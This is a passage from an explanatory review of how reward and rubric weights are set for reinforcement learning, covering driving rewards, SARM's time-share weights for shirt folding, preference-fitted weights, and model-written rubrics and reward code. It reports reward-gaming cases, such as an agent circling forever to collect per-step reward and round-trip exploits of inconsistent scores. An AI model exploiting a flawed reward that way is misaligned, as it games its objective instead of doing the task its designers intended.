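Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, but their criterion is easy to meet, because someone who tried four rewards had three abandoned ones, each with three chances to beat the final choice. The 5,196-reward experiment doesn't have this problem, though it covers only one small world.

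Such tuning can also distort research. Knox and colleagues point out that comparing algorithms under one reward favors the algorithm the engineer used to tune it. Tuning may also fit the reward to the wrong training time if the engineer tunes with short runs and then trains the final system for longer.

### How many crashes is a trip worth?

Knox and colleagues developed a test of hand-set weights that requires no training. They took the rewards from nine papers on autonomous driving and calculated each one's total for three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the last it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for crashing than for staying parked.

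They then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

total for parking = p × total for success + (1 − p) × total for a crash

Suppose a successful 1-kilometer trip earns 100, parking earns 0 and a trip that ends in a crash halfway totals −50. Driving and parking then score the same on average when one trip in three succeeds. Those three trips cover 2 kilometers and include two crashes, which makes 1 kilometer per crash. A car that crashes slightly less often than that scores higher than one that stays parked. To require 100,000 kilometers between crashes, the designer would have to lower the total for a crash to about −10 million.

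None of the nine rewards required a car to drive as safely as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated. The strictest would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so it measures what the written rewards imply, not how the trained cars drove.

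A huge crash penalty might teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move. Knox and colleagues consider this a training problem that shouldn't change the definition of good driving. The designer can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. This keeps the value of avoiding a crash separate from the temporary weight that helps the car learn.

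### The case for weights people can read

The best defense of hand-set weights is that other people can read, dispute and correct them. Knox and colleagues needed only arithmetic to find dangerous trade-offs in nine rewards. A banker who thinks 10 points for accuracy is too low in the liquidity rubric can propose 20. Neither would be possible if the trade-offs existed only inside a neural network.

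Designers often don't publish their full reward setup. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that ended a trip. Knox's team had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

People can also misjudge the effects of readable weights they wrote themselves. In Booth and colleagues' study, 16 of 30 trained people chose four numbers whose consequences they hadn't foreseen, so a reader needs to test weights as well as read them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how closely a reward's ranking of behavior matches a person's preferences, but cautions that the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

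*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the system should treat a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. The system considers which environments the designer had in mind and acts cautiously in new ones. In the food-and-water world, if the designer had tested only neighboring corners, the agent would have reason to doubt that the 0.5 per step for staying hungry was meant to apply when the food was farther away.

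## What do weights averaged or fitted from data measure?

Weights computed from data measure whatever the data recorded, such as how long people spent on a stage, which behavior came before success, or which of two answers raters preferred. Each can be a useful proxy for importance, but a person chose the proxy, and that choice can be easy to miss when the weight itself is computed.

### How SARM turns time into weights

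To build SARM, the progress estimator behind the T-shirt stages, Chen and colleagues recorded people remotely operating the robot's arms to fold T-shirts. They wrote a list of stages, and annotators marked the frames in each overhead recording where each stage began and ended.

A stage's weight is its average share of the recording time. If recording i lasts Tᵢ frames and stage k takes up Lᵢₖ of them, then over M recordings

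weight of stage k = (L₁ₖ/T₁ + L₂ₖ/T₂ + … + Lₘₖ/Tₘ) / M, where m = M

Within a stage, progress rises in a straight line. For frame t of a stage that starts at frame s and ends at frame e,

progress = total weight of the earlier stages + weight of this stage × (t − s)/(e − s)

With the five-stage weights of 5, 5, 25, 55 and 10 percent, a frame halfway through the folding has a progress of 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625, however long the operator took. Chen and colleagues trained one network to recognize the current stage and another to estimate how far the stage has advanced. The program combines their outputs using the second formula.

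### What a time share values

The last two columns show the progress earned per second under SARM's weights and under equal weights of 20 percent, assuming a 60-second demonstration that matches the average shares exactly.

| Stage | Seconds | Per second, time shares | Per second, equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grab | 3 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Move | 3 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Flatten | 15 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
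| Fold | 33 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Put away | 6 | 1.7% | 3.3% |

SARM weights each subgoal by its share of the time, so the whole fold is worth 11 times the grab because it takes 11 times as long, and every second adds the same progress. Under equal weights, a second of grabbing would add 11 times as much progress as a second of folding. The shirt's owner might also think folding matters most, but the recordings contain no evidence about that.

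The weights depend on the operators' habits. If the operators learned to flatten a shirt in half the time, the demonstration would last 52.5 seconds. Flattening's weight would fall from 25 to 14 percent and folding's would rise from 55 to 63 percent, even though folding would take as long as before.

Time shares do avoid the splitting effect. In the eight-stage version, the five folding motions have weights of 15, 13, 8, 9 and 9 percent. These total 54 percent, compared with 55 percent for the single folding stage. With equal weights, the same split would have raised the total weight of folding from 20 percent to 62.5 percent.

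Whether time is a poor stand-in also depends on how the designer uses it. Chen and colleagues mainly used progress to decide which moments of the demonstrations a robot should copy. Ordinary imitation, or *behavior cloning*, copies every moment equally. They instead weighted each moment by how much progress the operator made over the next 25 actions, a little under a second. A gain above 0.01 gives the moment full weight, a smaller gain partial weight, and a loss none.

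With time shares as weights, 25 actions in the 60-second demonstration gain about 0.014 in every stage, so the robot copies every moment at full weight. Under equal weights and the same threshold, they would gain 0.056 during the grab but only 0.005 during the fold, so the robot would copy the easy grab at full weight and the hard fold at less. For this purpose, time shares are a sensible way to compare an operator's pace in a stage with other people's pace in the same stage. They are much harder to defend as rewards that a robot keeps after failing, as with the unsealed surgical tray.

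### The choices that stay with people

People decided what went into the automatic averaging. Chen and colleagues chose the stages, and annotators judged where each one ended. The team excluded recordings that were missing any part of the full sequence or contained mistakes, so the weights do not include time spent recovering from mistakes. If operators make most of their mistakes while flattening, for example, flattening's weight does not reflect that extra time.

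The threshold of 0.01, another choice, corresponds to finishing the whole task in about 90 seconds, which only about the fastest 5 percent of demonstrations achieved. An operator who folds slowly to get a neater result has less influence on the robot than one who folds quickly, unless the slower method leads to better progress scores.

### Labels from frame position

A simpler method needs no stages. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labeled frame t of a T-frame demonstration with a progress of t/T. These labels let the team train a reward model on about five demonstrations per task in the robot's own setting, plus a large public collection of robot videos.

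Successful demonstrations contain no failures to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues made artificial ones by playing parts of videos backward. If a video of a robot grasping a cup is followed by the same frames in reverse, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the progress labels fall. When the robot later practiced a new task, it received the predicted progress at each step, plus a bonus when a human supervisor confirmed success.

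Measuring progress by frame position gives the same state different values in different recordings. In the 60-second demonstration, the shirt is flat after 21 seconds, so its progress value is 0.35. If another operator takes 30 seconds to flatten the shirt instead of 15, it is flat after 36 of 75 seconds, and the value is 0.48. Chen and colleagues found that a fully flattened shirt could get a value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

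*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second problem. The gain over H frames is always H/T, so within one video an operator gets as much credit for letting the cloth slip and wrinkle as for smoothing it. SARM's labels have a milder version of this fault, because progress also rises steadily within each stage.

Zhao and colleagues corrected the labels by comparing demonstrations. For each frame, their program finds the most similar-looking frame in each of the other videos, within limits on similarity and timing, and averages those frames' labels. If a slow operator's shirt is flat at 0.50 and the matching frames in three other videos are at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the corrected label is 0.35. The labels still measure time, but they now use the typical operator's time. After this correction, 13.4 percent of frames in 150 cloth-folding demonstrations showed a loss of progress over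 the following 1.7 seconds, approximately.

A robot trained with the corrected labels succeeded in 142 of 180 attempts, against 131 for one trained without progress labels. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. The comparison also doesn't test the correction, because neither robot was trained with the uncorrected time labels.

Robots often lose progress outside demonstrations. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems for judging robots on 1,117 videos of real attempts. The robot lost progress at least once in more than half of the attempts, and none of the systems detected such losses reliably. In one video, a robot told to put books back knocked over the shelf, and only five of the nine systems compared on that video withdrew the credit. When elapsed time and the state of the task diverged, most systems followed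 elapsed time. The test did not include SARM.

### Did the stages help?

Chen and colleagues trained four policies and gave each 12 attempts at folding a flat shirt and 12 at the full task from a crumpled one. These are the successes at the end of training:

| Training method | From flat | From crumpled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitating all 200 hours of demonstrations | 1 | 0 |
| Imitating only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
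| Weighting moments with a ReWiND reward model | 6 | 3 |
| Weighting moments with SARM | 10 | 8 |

The advantage of SARM's policy over plain imitation is too large to be due to chance. Its advantage over ReWiND's is less certain, with only 12 attempts each, but it also appeared halfway through training, when SARM's policy had 7 and 6 successes and ReWiND's had 1 and 1.

SARM also classified robot attempts more accurately than ReWiND. It correctly sorted 35 of 36 into successes, partial successes and failures, while ReWiND correctly sorted 27. In one failure, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. SARM's progress estimate reflected the failure, but ReWiND's was high at the end.

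The sorting rule also depends on the weights. To count as a success, an attempt needed final progress above 0.8 and average progress above 0.6 over its last third. Progress is 0.90 when the shirt is folded but not put away, so an attempt that ends there could count as a success, even though the trials of the four policies required the shirt to be in the corner.

These results support dividing the task into stages, but they don't show that time shares are the right weights, because none of the comparisons kept the stages and changed only the shares. SARM also has a separate network for recognizing stages, which ReWiND lacks.

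The experiments also don't show how many stages the task should be divided into, because the five-stage and eight-stage annotations came from different datasets. A model trained only on the five-stage annotations, with 500 demonstrations, sorted 32 of the 36 attempts correctly. One trained only on the eight-stage annotations, with 200 demonstrations, sorted 20 correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller, less varied dataset. The model trained on both datasets sorted 35 correctly.

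### SARM2 drops the stage weights

SARM needs a new stage list and new annotations for each task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lists with 21 actions that recur across tasks, such as picking, placing, folding and pressing. One network recognizes the current action, and its output determines which parts of a second network estimate progress.

The actions have no weights. For frame t of a T-frame demonstration, the second network learns to predict −(T − t)/T, the negative of the fraction of the video that remains. This equals t/T − 1, which is ReWiND's label minus 1. SARM2 therefore uses stages to improve the estimate but returns to frame position to define the target.

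Chen and colleagues added people's judgments later. They collected about 100 attempts by an early version of the robot, divided them into segments and labeled each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. This took two to three hours per task. They then used the labels to retrain the reward model.

One task was to wipe letters off a small whiteboard. The robot sometimes steadied the board by gripping the lower bar of its stand, so the board tilted with every stroke. The board still got cleaner, but Chen and colleagues labeled these segments as adjustment, which earns zero reward. They describe the label as a way to add human preference. After further training, the robot stopped using this grip. A weight based on time would have given credit for the wiping however the robot held the board.

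After three rounds of practice with SARM2's rewards, the robot folded flat shorts in 12 of 12 attempts and crumpled shorts in 8 of 12, and cleaned the whiteboard in 18 of 20. Before practice, it had succeeded 7, 4 and 10 times. With a reward only for success, it finished at 7, 2 and 11. Another reward model, Robometer, was trained on the same human labels and reached 10, 5 and 13, so the labels alone don't explain SARM2's results. The success-only version didn't use those labels, which may partly explain its weaker results.

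### Weights fitted to outcomes

If a task has a separate measure of success, a program can search for the weights that best predict it, treating each weight as an estimate. Researchers similarly score a step of mathematical reasoning by how often solutions that continue from it succeed.

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted rubric weights for agents that fix software bugs. Running an agent to the end and testing its fix is expensive, so they stopped each attempt after 40 steps and had a judge score it with the rubric. A language model wrote the criteria and initial weights for each task after comparing past attempts that passed the tests with attempts that failed. Yao and colleagues found that the model often gave too much weight to secondary behavior.

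Yao and colleagues then searched for weights that made the rubric agree with the tests as often as possible. The rubric agrees on a pair of attempts, one that passed and one that failed, if it scores the passing one higher. On 3,410 pairs not used in the search, fitting raised agreement from 66.4 to 72.9 percent. During the agent's training, agreement averaged 60.9 percent. They caution against comparing this figure directly with the others, partly because the agent's behavior moved away from the attempts used to build the rubrics.

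The trained agent solved 51.6 percent of test problems, compared with 49.7 percent for an agent trained on complete attempts and test results. The method also used about half as much computation, measured in words processed, at a matched point in training. The comparison tested early stopping and the rubric together, so it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

Fitting the weights to software test results assumes that the tests are correct. If clear code doesn't make an attempt more likely to pass, the results give no basis for giving clarity any weight, even if the software's maintainers care about it. Yao and colleagues cite studies showing that such tests sometimes accept bad fixes and reject good ones, and those errors would affect the fitted weights.

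Ranking pairs correctly also doesn't fully determine the weights. Suppose the passing attempt reproduced the bug and the failing one only read the relevant files. A rubric that gives 51 points for reproducing the bug and 49 for reading the files ranks the pair correctly, and so does one that gives 90 and 10. But an agent that only read the files would get 49 points under the first rubric and 10 under the second.

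The outcome used to fit weights should also be independent of the scores. As one check on its scoring formula, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) weighted each component in proportion to its correlation with report acceptance. But acceptance came from a rule applied to the same components, so the correlations partly reflected that rule. The ranking of the three agents was the same under these weights and every other set the paper tried.

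### Weights fitted to people's judgments

Where nothing like a software test exists, weights are usually fitted to human judgments. *Autorubric* (2026) used regression on marks that teaching assistants had given students to estimate how many points each criterion had been worth. On three of four questions, the estimated weights were close to the 1 or 2 points in the original scheme and explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in marks. On the fourth, they explained only 54 percent. One cause was that the assistants had judged 13 students' answers as a whole, giving full marks without ticking any criteria. This method treats past grading as correct, and it works only if the graders added up points.

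More often, people compare two answers and pick the better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how language models should use stored information about a user, gives the standard formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Each reply's score can be a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. Suppose one reply about chest pain meets only the criterion for calling an ambulance, and another meets only the one for listing warning signs. If raters prefer the first reply 73 percent of the time, the ambulance criterion gets a weight 1 higher than the warning-signs criterion. The gap is 2 at 88 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent.

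These weights measure how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. If 99 percent of raters slightly prefer short sentences to long ones, the fitted gap between those two options is larger than the gap for a matter of life and death on which raters split 73 to 27.

Frequency can also stand in for importance, much as time does in SARM. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write weighted rubrics for emotional-support conversations. The model gets one reward when its rubric scores the reply people preferred above the one they rejected, and another when its weights rank the types of support by how often they appear in the preferred reply. If that reply reassures the person four times and mentions a crisis line once, the second reward favors a higher weight for reassurance than for the crisis line.

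*Auto-Rubric* (2025) fits written criteria instead of numerical weights. It generates criteria that explain why people preferred one answer to another, then condenses them into a short list. People can read and edit the list, but a requirement that never affected a choice in the data is unlikely to appear on it.

Numerical weights fitted from comparisons also can't measure the value of something every reply includes. If every chest-pain reply in the dataset advises calling an ambulance, no comparison depends on that advice. A weight of 5 points then fits the data as well as a weight of zero, and a model trained with the zero weight would not be rewarded for continuing to give the advice.

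One safeguard is to compare the weights with experts' opinions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about importance and tests whether they rank the criteria as an expert panel does. It also calculates the largest share of the score an answer can keep after missing one essential criterion. If the panel considers only the ambulance advice essential, a reply without it can keep 50 percent under the original chest-pain rubric, or 100 percent if the advice has a fitted weight of zero.

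## What happens when a model chooses the stages and weights?

A language model can write a separate rubric for every question in a training set, which experts can't do at scale. Training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on experts' rubrics in one comparison and somewhat worse in another. The evidence that the weights help is weaker. One experiment found no benefit from them, although a more careful way of choosing them improved results by a few percentage points. People still choose the numbers that turn a model's judgments into rewards.

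### Four labels, four numbers

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics this way for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini, both from OpenAI, received a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria that a judge could check one at a time. The model gave each criterion both a number and an importance label. For the weighted-sum version of their reward, Gunjal and colleagues set the model's numbers aside and assigned a value to each label by hand:

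| Label | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Essential | 1.0 |
| Important | 0.7 |
| Optional | 0.3 |
| Pitfall (credit for avoiding a mistake) | 0.9 |

Under these values, one important item and one optional item together make up for a missing essential one. The four numbers apply to all 154,808 criteria in the medical set.

One published rubric shows how much the conversion can matter. Its question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. Suppose one reply uses the formula and recommends all 780 units, and another recommends 150 and explains why.

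| Criterion | Model's number | Label weight | 780-unit reply | 150-unit reply |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the dose is partial | 4 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then the lower dose | 3 | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidity is severe and needs care | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
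| Pitfall: omits the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0.9 | Omits it | Avoids the pitfall |

With the model's own numbers, both replies score 9. With the label weights, the 780-unit reply gets 2.0 of 5.3 points and the safer reply gets 2.6. The results differ mainly because the model gave the pitfall a fifth of the weight of an essential item, while the researchers gave it nine-tenths.

The best results came when the judge read the rubric and its labels and returned one overall mark, without using a formula. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but hard to tune.

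### A million criteria from web pages

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, had models write the questions as well. Their program starts with ordinary web documents and proceeds in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discards documents that are poorly written or too thin to support a question.
2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigns each remaining document a subject and up to three kinds of reader, such as a doctor or a family caregiver.
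3. Gemini writes a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric together.
4. Claude checks all three, and the program discards any set that fails.

This produced 101,847 questions with 1,108,163 criteria, about a quarter of them penalties for mistakes. The final check tests whether the weights are valid and "sufficiently diverse," so a rubric whose criteria matter equally might fail. It doesn't test whether a specialist would agree with the weights.

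In one medical example, naming the virus HSV-1 earns 10 points, and leaving out the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine loses 10. The source document presumably stressed that distinction. A weight written this way may depend more on what one web page emphasized than on what a patient needs to know.

### How good are the criteria?

HealthBench allows a direct comparison, because physicians wrote its rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions with different rewards, then tested it on 1,000 others:

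| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---:|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close to rank. The reference answer mattered more, since a rubric written without one did hardly better than just comparing replies with the reference. Much of the expertise in the best model-written rubrics may therefore have come from whoever wrote the reference answers.

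*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics. Training on them beat training on o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine measures. The scores were 61.0 versus 58.8 percent on a test of general questions, and 39.2 versus 37.1 percent on expert science and mathematics questions. Both tests were graded with human-written rubrics, which may favor models trained on the same kind of rubric.

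Writing criteria for each question also doesn't guarantee better training. Li and colleagues compared their tailored rubrics with a fixed list of general qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, applied to every question. The tailored rubrics scored higher on a test of following precise instructions, with 54.9 percent against 45.7. On HealthBench they scored lower, with 41.5 against 46.0, and even a judge with no rubric did better, at 44.4. The tailored rubrics differed from the general list in both criteria and weights, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the lower HealthBench score.

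A model's criteria can improve if it sees better examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric, compare two strong answers that the rubric scored highly, and add criteria that told them apart. Their reason for using strong answers is mathematical. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained model produces an answer with probability proportional to

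original probability × e^(reward / β)

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 0.2, raising an answer's reward from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its relative probability by about 12, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 multiplies it by 1.6. Errors in ranking the best answers therefore do the most damage.

Four rounds of refinement with strong, varied answers raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351 and its score on PRBench's finance questions from 0.269 to 0.302. One round with weaker answers lowered the HealthBench score to 0.291.

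### How good are the weights?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on rubrics with the importance labels removed. It scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 percent with the labels. This doesn't show that labels hurt, because training on apparently the same kind of rubric gave 35.9 percent in their other comparison. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. The extra criteria seem to have helped more than the labels, which fits Dawes's findings about equal weights.

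Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, isolated the weights by keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. Their method estimates weights from the question and the criteria alone, before anyone answers. GPT-4.1 says which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other. Otherwise the two count as equal. The program puts these ratios in a matrix A and finds the weights w that satisfy

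Aw = λw

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A and the weights add up to 1. If all the ratios fit together, the weights reproduce them exactly. If they conflict, the weights are a compromise, and when the conflict is large, the program asks the model to reconsider.

Suppose that GPT-4.1 ranks the three chest-pain criteria in the obvious order: ambulance, warning signs, plain language. With α at 2, their weights are 49, 31 and 20 percent, so a reply that meets only the last two criteria scores slightly higher than one that only advises calling an ambulance. With α at 4, the weights are 64, 26 and 10 percent, and the ambulance reply scores much higher. The model's ranking is the same in both cases, but α determines whether the other two criteria can make up for missing ambulance advice. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each test.

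Their tests used pairs of answers with a known preference. The table shows how often the preferred answer scored higher under equal weights, numbers that the model assigned directly, importance labels like Gunjal and colleagues', and the pairwise method:

| Test | Equal | Direct numbers | Labels | Pairwise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
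| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

Weights the model gave directly as numbers were barely better than equal weights, and sometimes worse. The pairwise method scored between 1.3 and 4.2 points higher than equal weights. Choosing α separately for each test may slightly inflate that gain. But on the four tests where Yang and colleagues varied α, every value they tried from 2 upward beat the best alternative on average.

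Training with the pairwise weights also raised scores more than training with equal weights. On Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 51.9 percent before training, 56.2 percent after training with equal weights and 59.8 percent after training with pairwise weights. The newer Qwen3-4B scored 73.5, 74.5 and 76.5 percent, respectively.

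None of these experiments compared a model's weights with an expert's for the same criteria. Ranking answers correctly is weaker evidence that the weights are right, because many sets of weights can produce the same ranking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge needed to judge which criterion matters more.

### Rubrics that change during training

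A rubric written before training can't cover every way answers will improve or go wrong. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. A reply that also adds an irrelevant fact about the chemistry still earns the 9 points.

The method adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, it collects eight answers from the current model and eight from an earlier version. For each pair of answers, o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and writes new criteria with weights. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones, which number 10 on average for general questions and 18 for expert ones.

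The human criteria stay in the reward, but their share of the total shrinks when the model adds others. If the model added two 5-point criteria to the 10-point chest-pain rubric, the ambulance advice would still be worth 5 points, but its share would fall from 50 to 25 percent.

Rezaei and colleagues use a proof to justify adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric leaves some out, the error in the direction of training is at most a constant times the total size of the missing weights. The proof assumes the weights already in the rubric are correct. A new criterion reduces the bound if it belongs in the true reward and has the right weight, but a mistaken one adds error.

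They tested the result against fixed human rubrics. The added criteria raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 percent on general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 percent on expert ones. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. After a correction for answer length, it rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, removed the human rubric. In their method, RACE, a single model, Qwen3-8B, both writes the rubrics and answers the questions. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers and never changes. When varied answers to a question get nearly equal scores, the program stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Once too many groups of answers score high and nearly equal, training switches from answering to rubric writing. The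 model then writes new rubrics for the stored questions, and each rubric earns

reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The gap is the judge's score for the previously higher answer minus its score for the other. This discourages the model from writing rubrics that every answer passes, because they would produce no gap. But it treats the old ranking as correct, so an accidental preference in the old rubric can become the standard for the next one. Suppose the old scores were 0.62 and 0.60. A new rubric that puts the first answer ahead by 0.05 earns 1, and one that puts the second ahead by 0.05 earns −1, even if the second answer is better.

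The fixed judge and stored answers keep the target from drifting freely, but only an outside test can show whether that target is good. On eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the model trained with RACE averaged 73.0 percent, compared with 71.0 percent using fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 70.1 percent using fixed rubrics from Qwen3-8B. Changing the rubric did not always help. RLCER, an earlier method that trains one model in both roles together, averaged 68.6 percent, while EvoLM, which alternates between the roles every 50 steps, averaged 71.3 percent.

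### Models that write reward programs

For robots and games, a language model can write the reward as computer code. Eureka, a system from 2024, tested hundreds of such programs in simulation and used the results to guide the next round of writing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied why the programs fail. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a simple grid world and had it write a reward function for an agent. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. These are average success rates over ten runs:

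| Task | No partial credit | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

On DoorKey, an estimated 96 percent of the variation between first attempts came from which reward function the model wrote, and very little came from the agent's training. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 66 to 100 percent.

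Some of the model's reward functions repeated mistakes that people had made decades earlier. One function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the attempt, the agent does better by never finishing. In the experiment, it walked in circles and solved the task about 5 percent of the time. Other functions used the wrong codes for the agent's actions, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

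Before each revision, a program briefly trained an agent and gave the model the agent's reward and success rate, along with warnings about likely faults. One warning appeared when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. On KeyCorridor, revision reached a success rate of only 11.5 percent with neither the warnings nor a list of common faults, and 70.7 percent with the list alone.

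Wang and colleagues then gave the model the same list and a full description of the environment for its first attempt. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. Much of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model in advance what a bad reward looks like.

None of these programs had to use potential-based shaping, which would have removed any gain from walking in circles. Bahrpeyma's review describes newer methods that use it, with potentials from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. If the model sets the potential for an open door too low, the agent may learn more slowly, but its best policy stays the same.

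The guarantee holds only if the scores are consistent, though. If a change of camera angle makes the model score the same scene higher when the agent arrives than when it leaves, the agent can again gain reward from round trips, unless the program stores the arrival score and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

### Related models in every role

In most of these experiments, models wrote the rubric, judged the answers and learned from the result, and some of the models were closely related:

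| Study | Writes the rubric | Judges during training | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o or o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-8B |
| Rezaei and colleagues | People, then o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | The same Qwen3-8B |

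Related models may share a bias and so fail to catch it. If the model that writes the rubric is biased toward long lists, the rubric may reward them, a related judge may accept them, and the learner will produce more of them. A final evaluation by another related model could then count the lists as an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners in the final comparison, so that different preferences in the two roles couldn't affect the result. On health questions, refining the rubric with strong, varied answers raised the win rate against another model from 21.7 to 34.4 percent. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also improved, making it less likely that the gain reflected only a preference shared by the rubric writer and the judge. But after the single round of refinement with weaker answers, the win rate rose only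 slightly, to 22.4 percent, and the HealthBench score fell.

HealthBench is only partly independent, because physicians wrote the criteria and points but a model decides whether each answer meets them. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for those decisions in both training and testing. Tests with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice science questions, avoid this problem. On those questions, their best rubric method beat a judge's overall mark by about 7 percent in relative terms, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench. But tests with fixed answers can't assess the weights for qualities like tact or clarity, which have no answer key.

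### The case for letting models do it

The best argument for model-written rubrics is that most questions would otherwise have no specific rubric. Rubrics written by experts, such as those for HealthBench and PaperBench, take a great deal of labor, whereas Li and colleagues' program produced more than 20 times as many criteria as HealthBench has. Gunjal and colleagues also found that training with a fixed list of general criteria produced a worse model than training with rubrics written for each question, because the general list missed what each question required.

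Models are less consistent than this argument implies. Yang and colleagues asked about each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can change a model's answer, and Wang and colleagues got very different reward functions from the same description. Repeated queries and checks can reduce this variation, but comparing ten criteria in both orders takes 90 queries for each question, before any revision.

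Experts can also influence the weights without writing every rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest letting them supply some of the comparisons in specialized fields. A few physicians could review Gunjal and colleagues' label table in an afternoon. If they decided that an important item and an optional one together should not make up for a missing essential one, changing one number in the table would correct this in all 20,166 medical rubrics.

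## How is credit divided among the steps of a reasoning chain?

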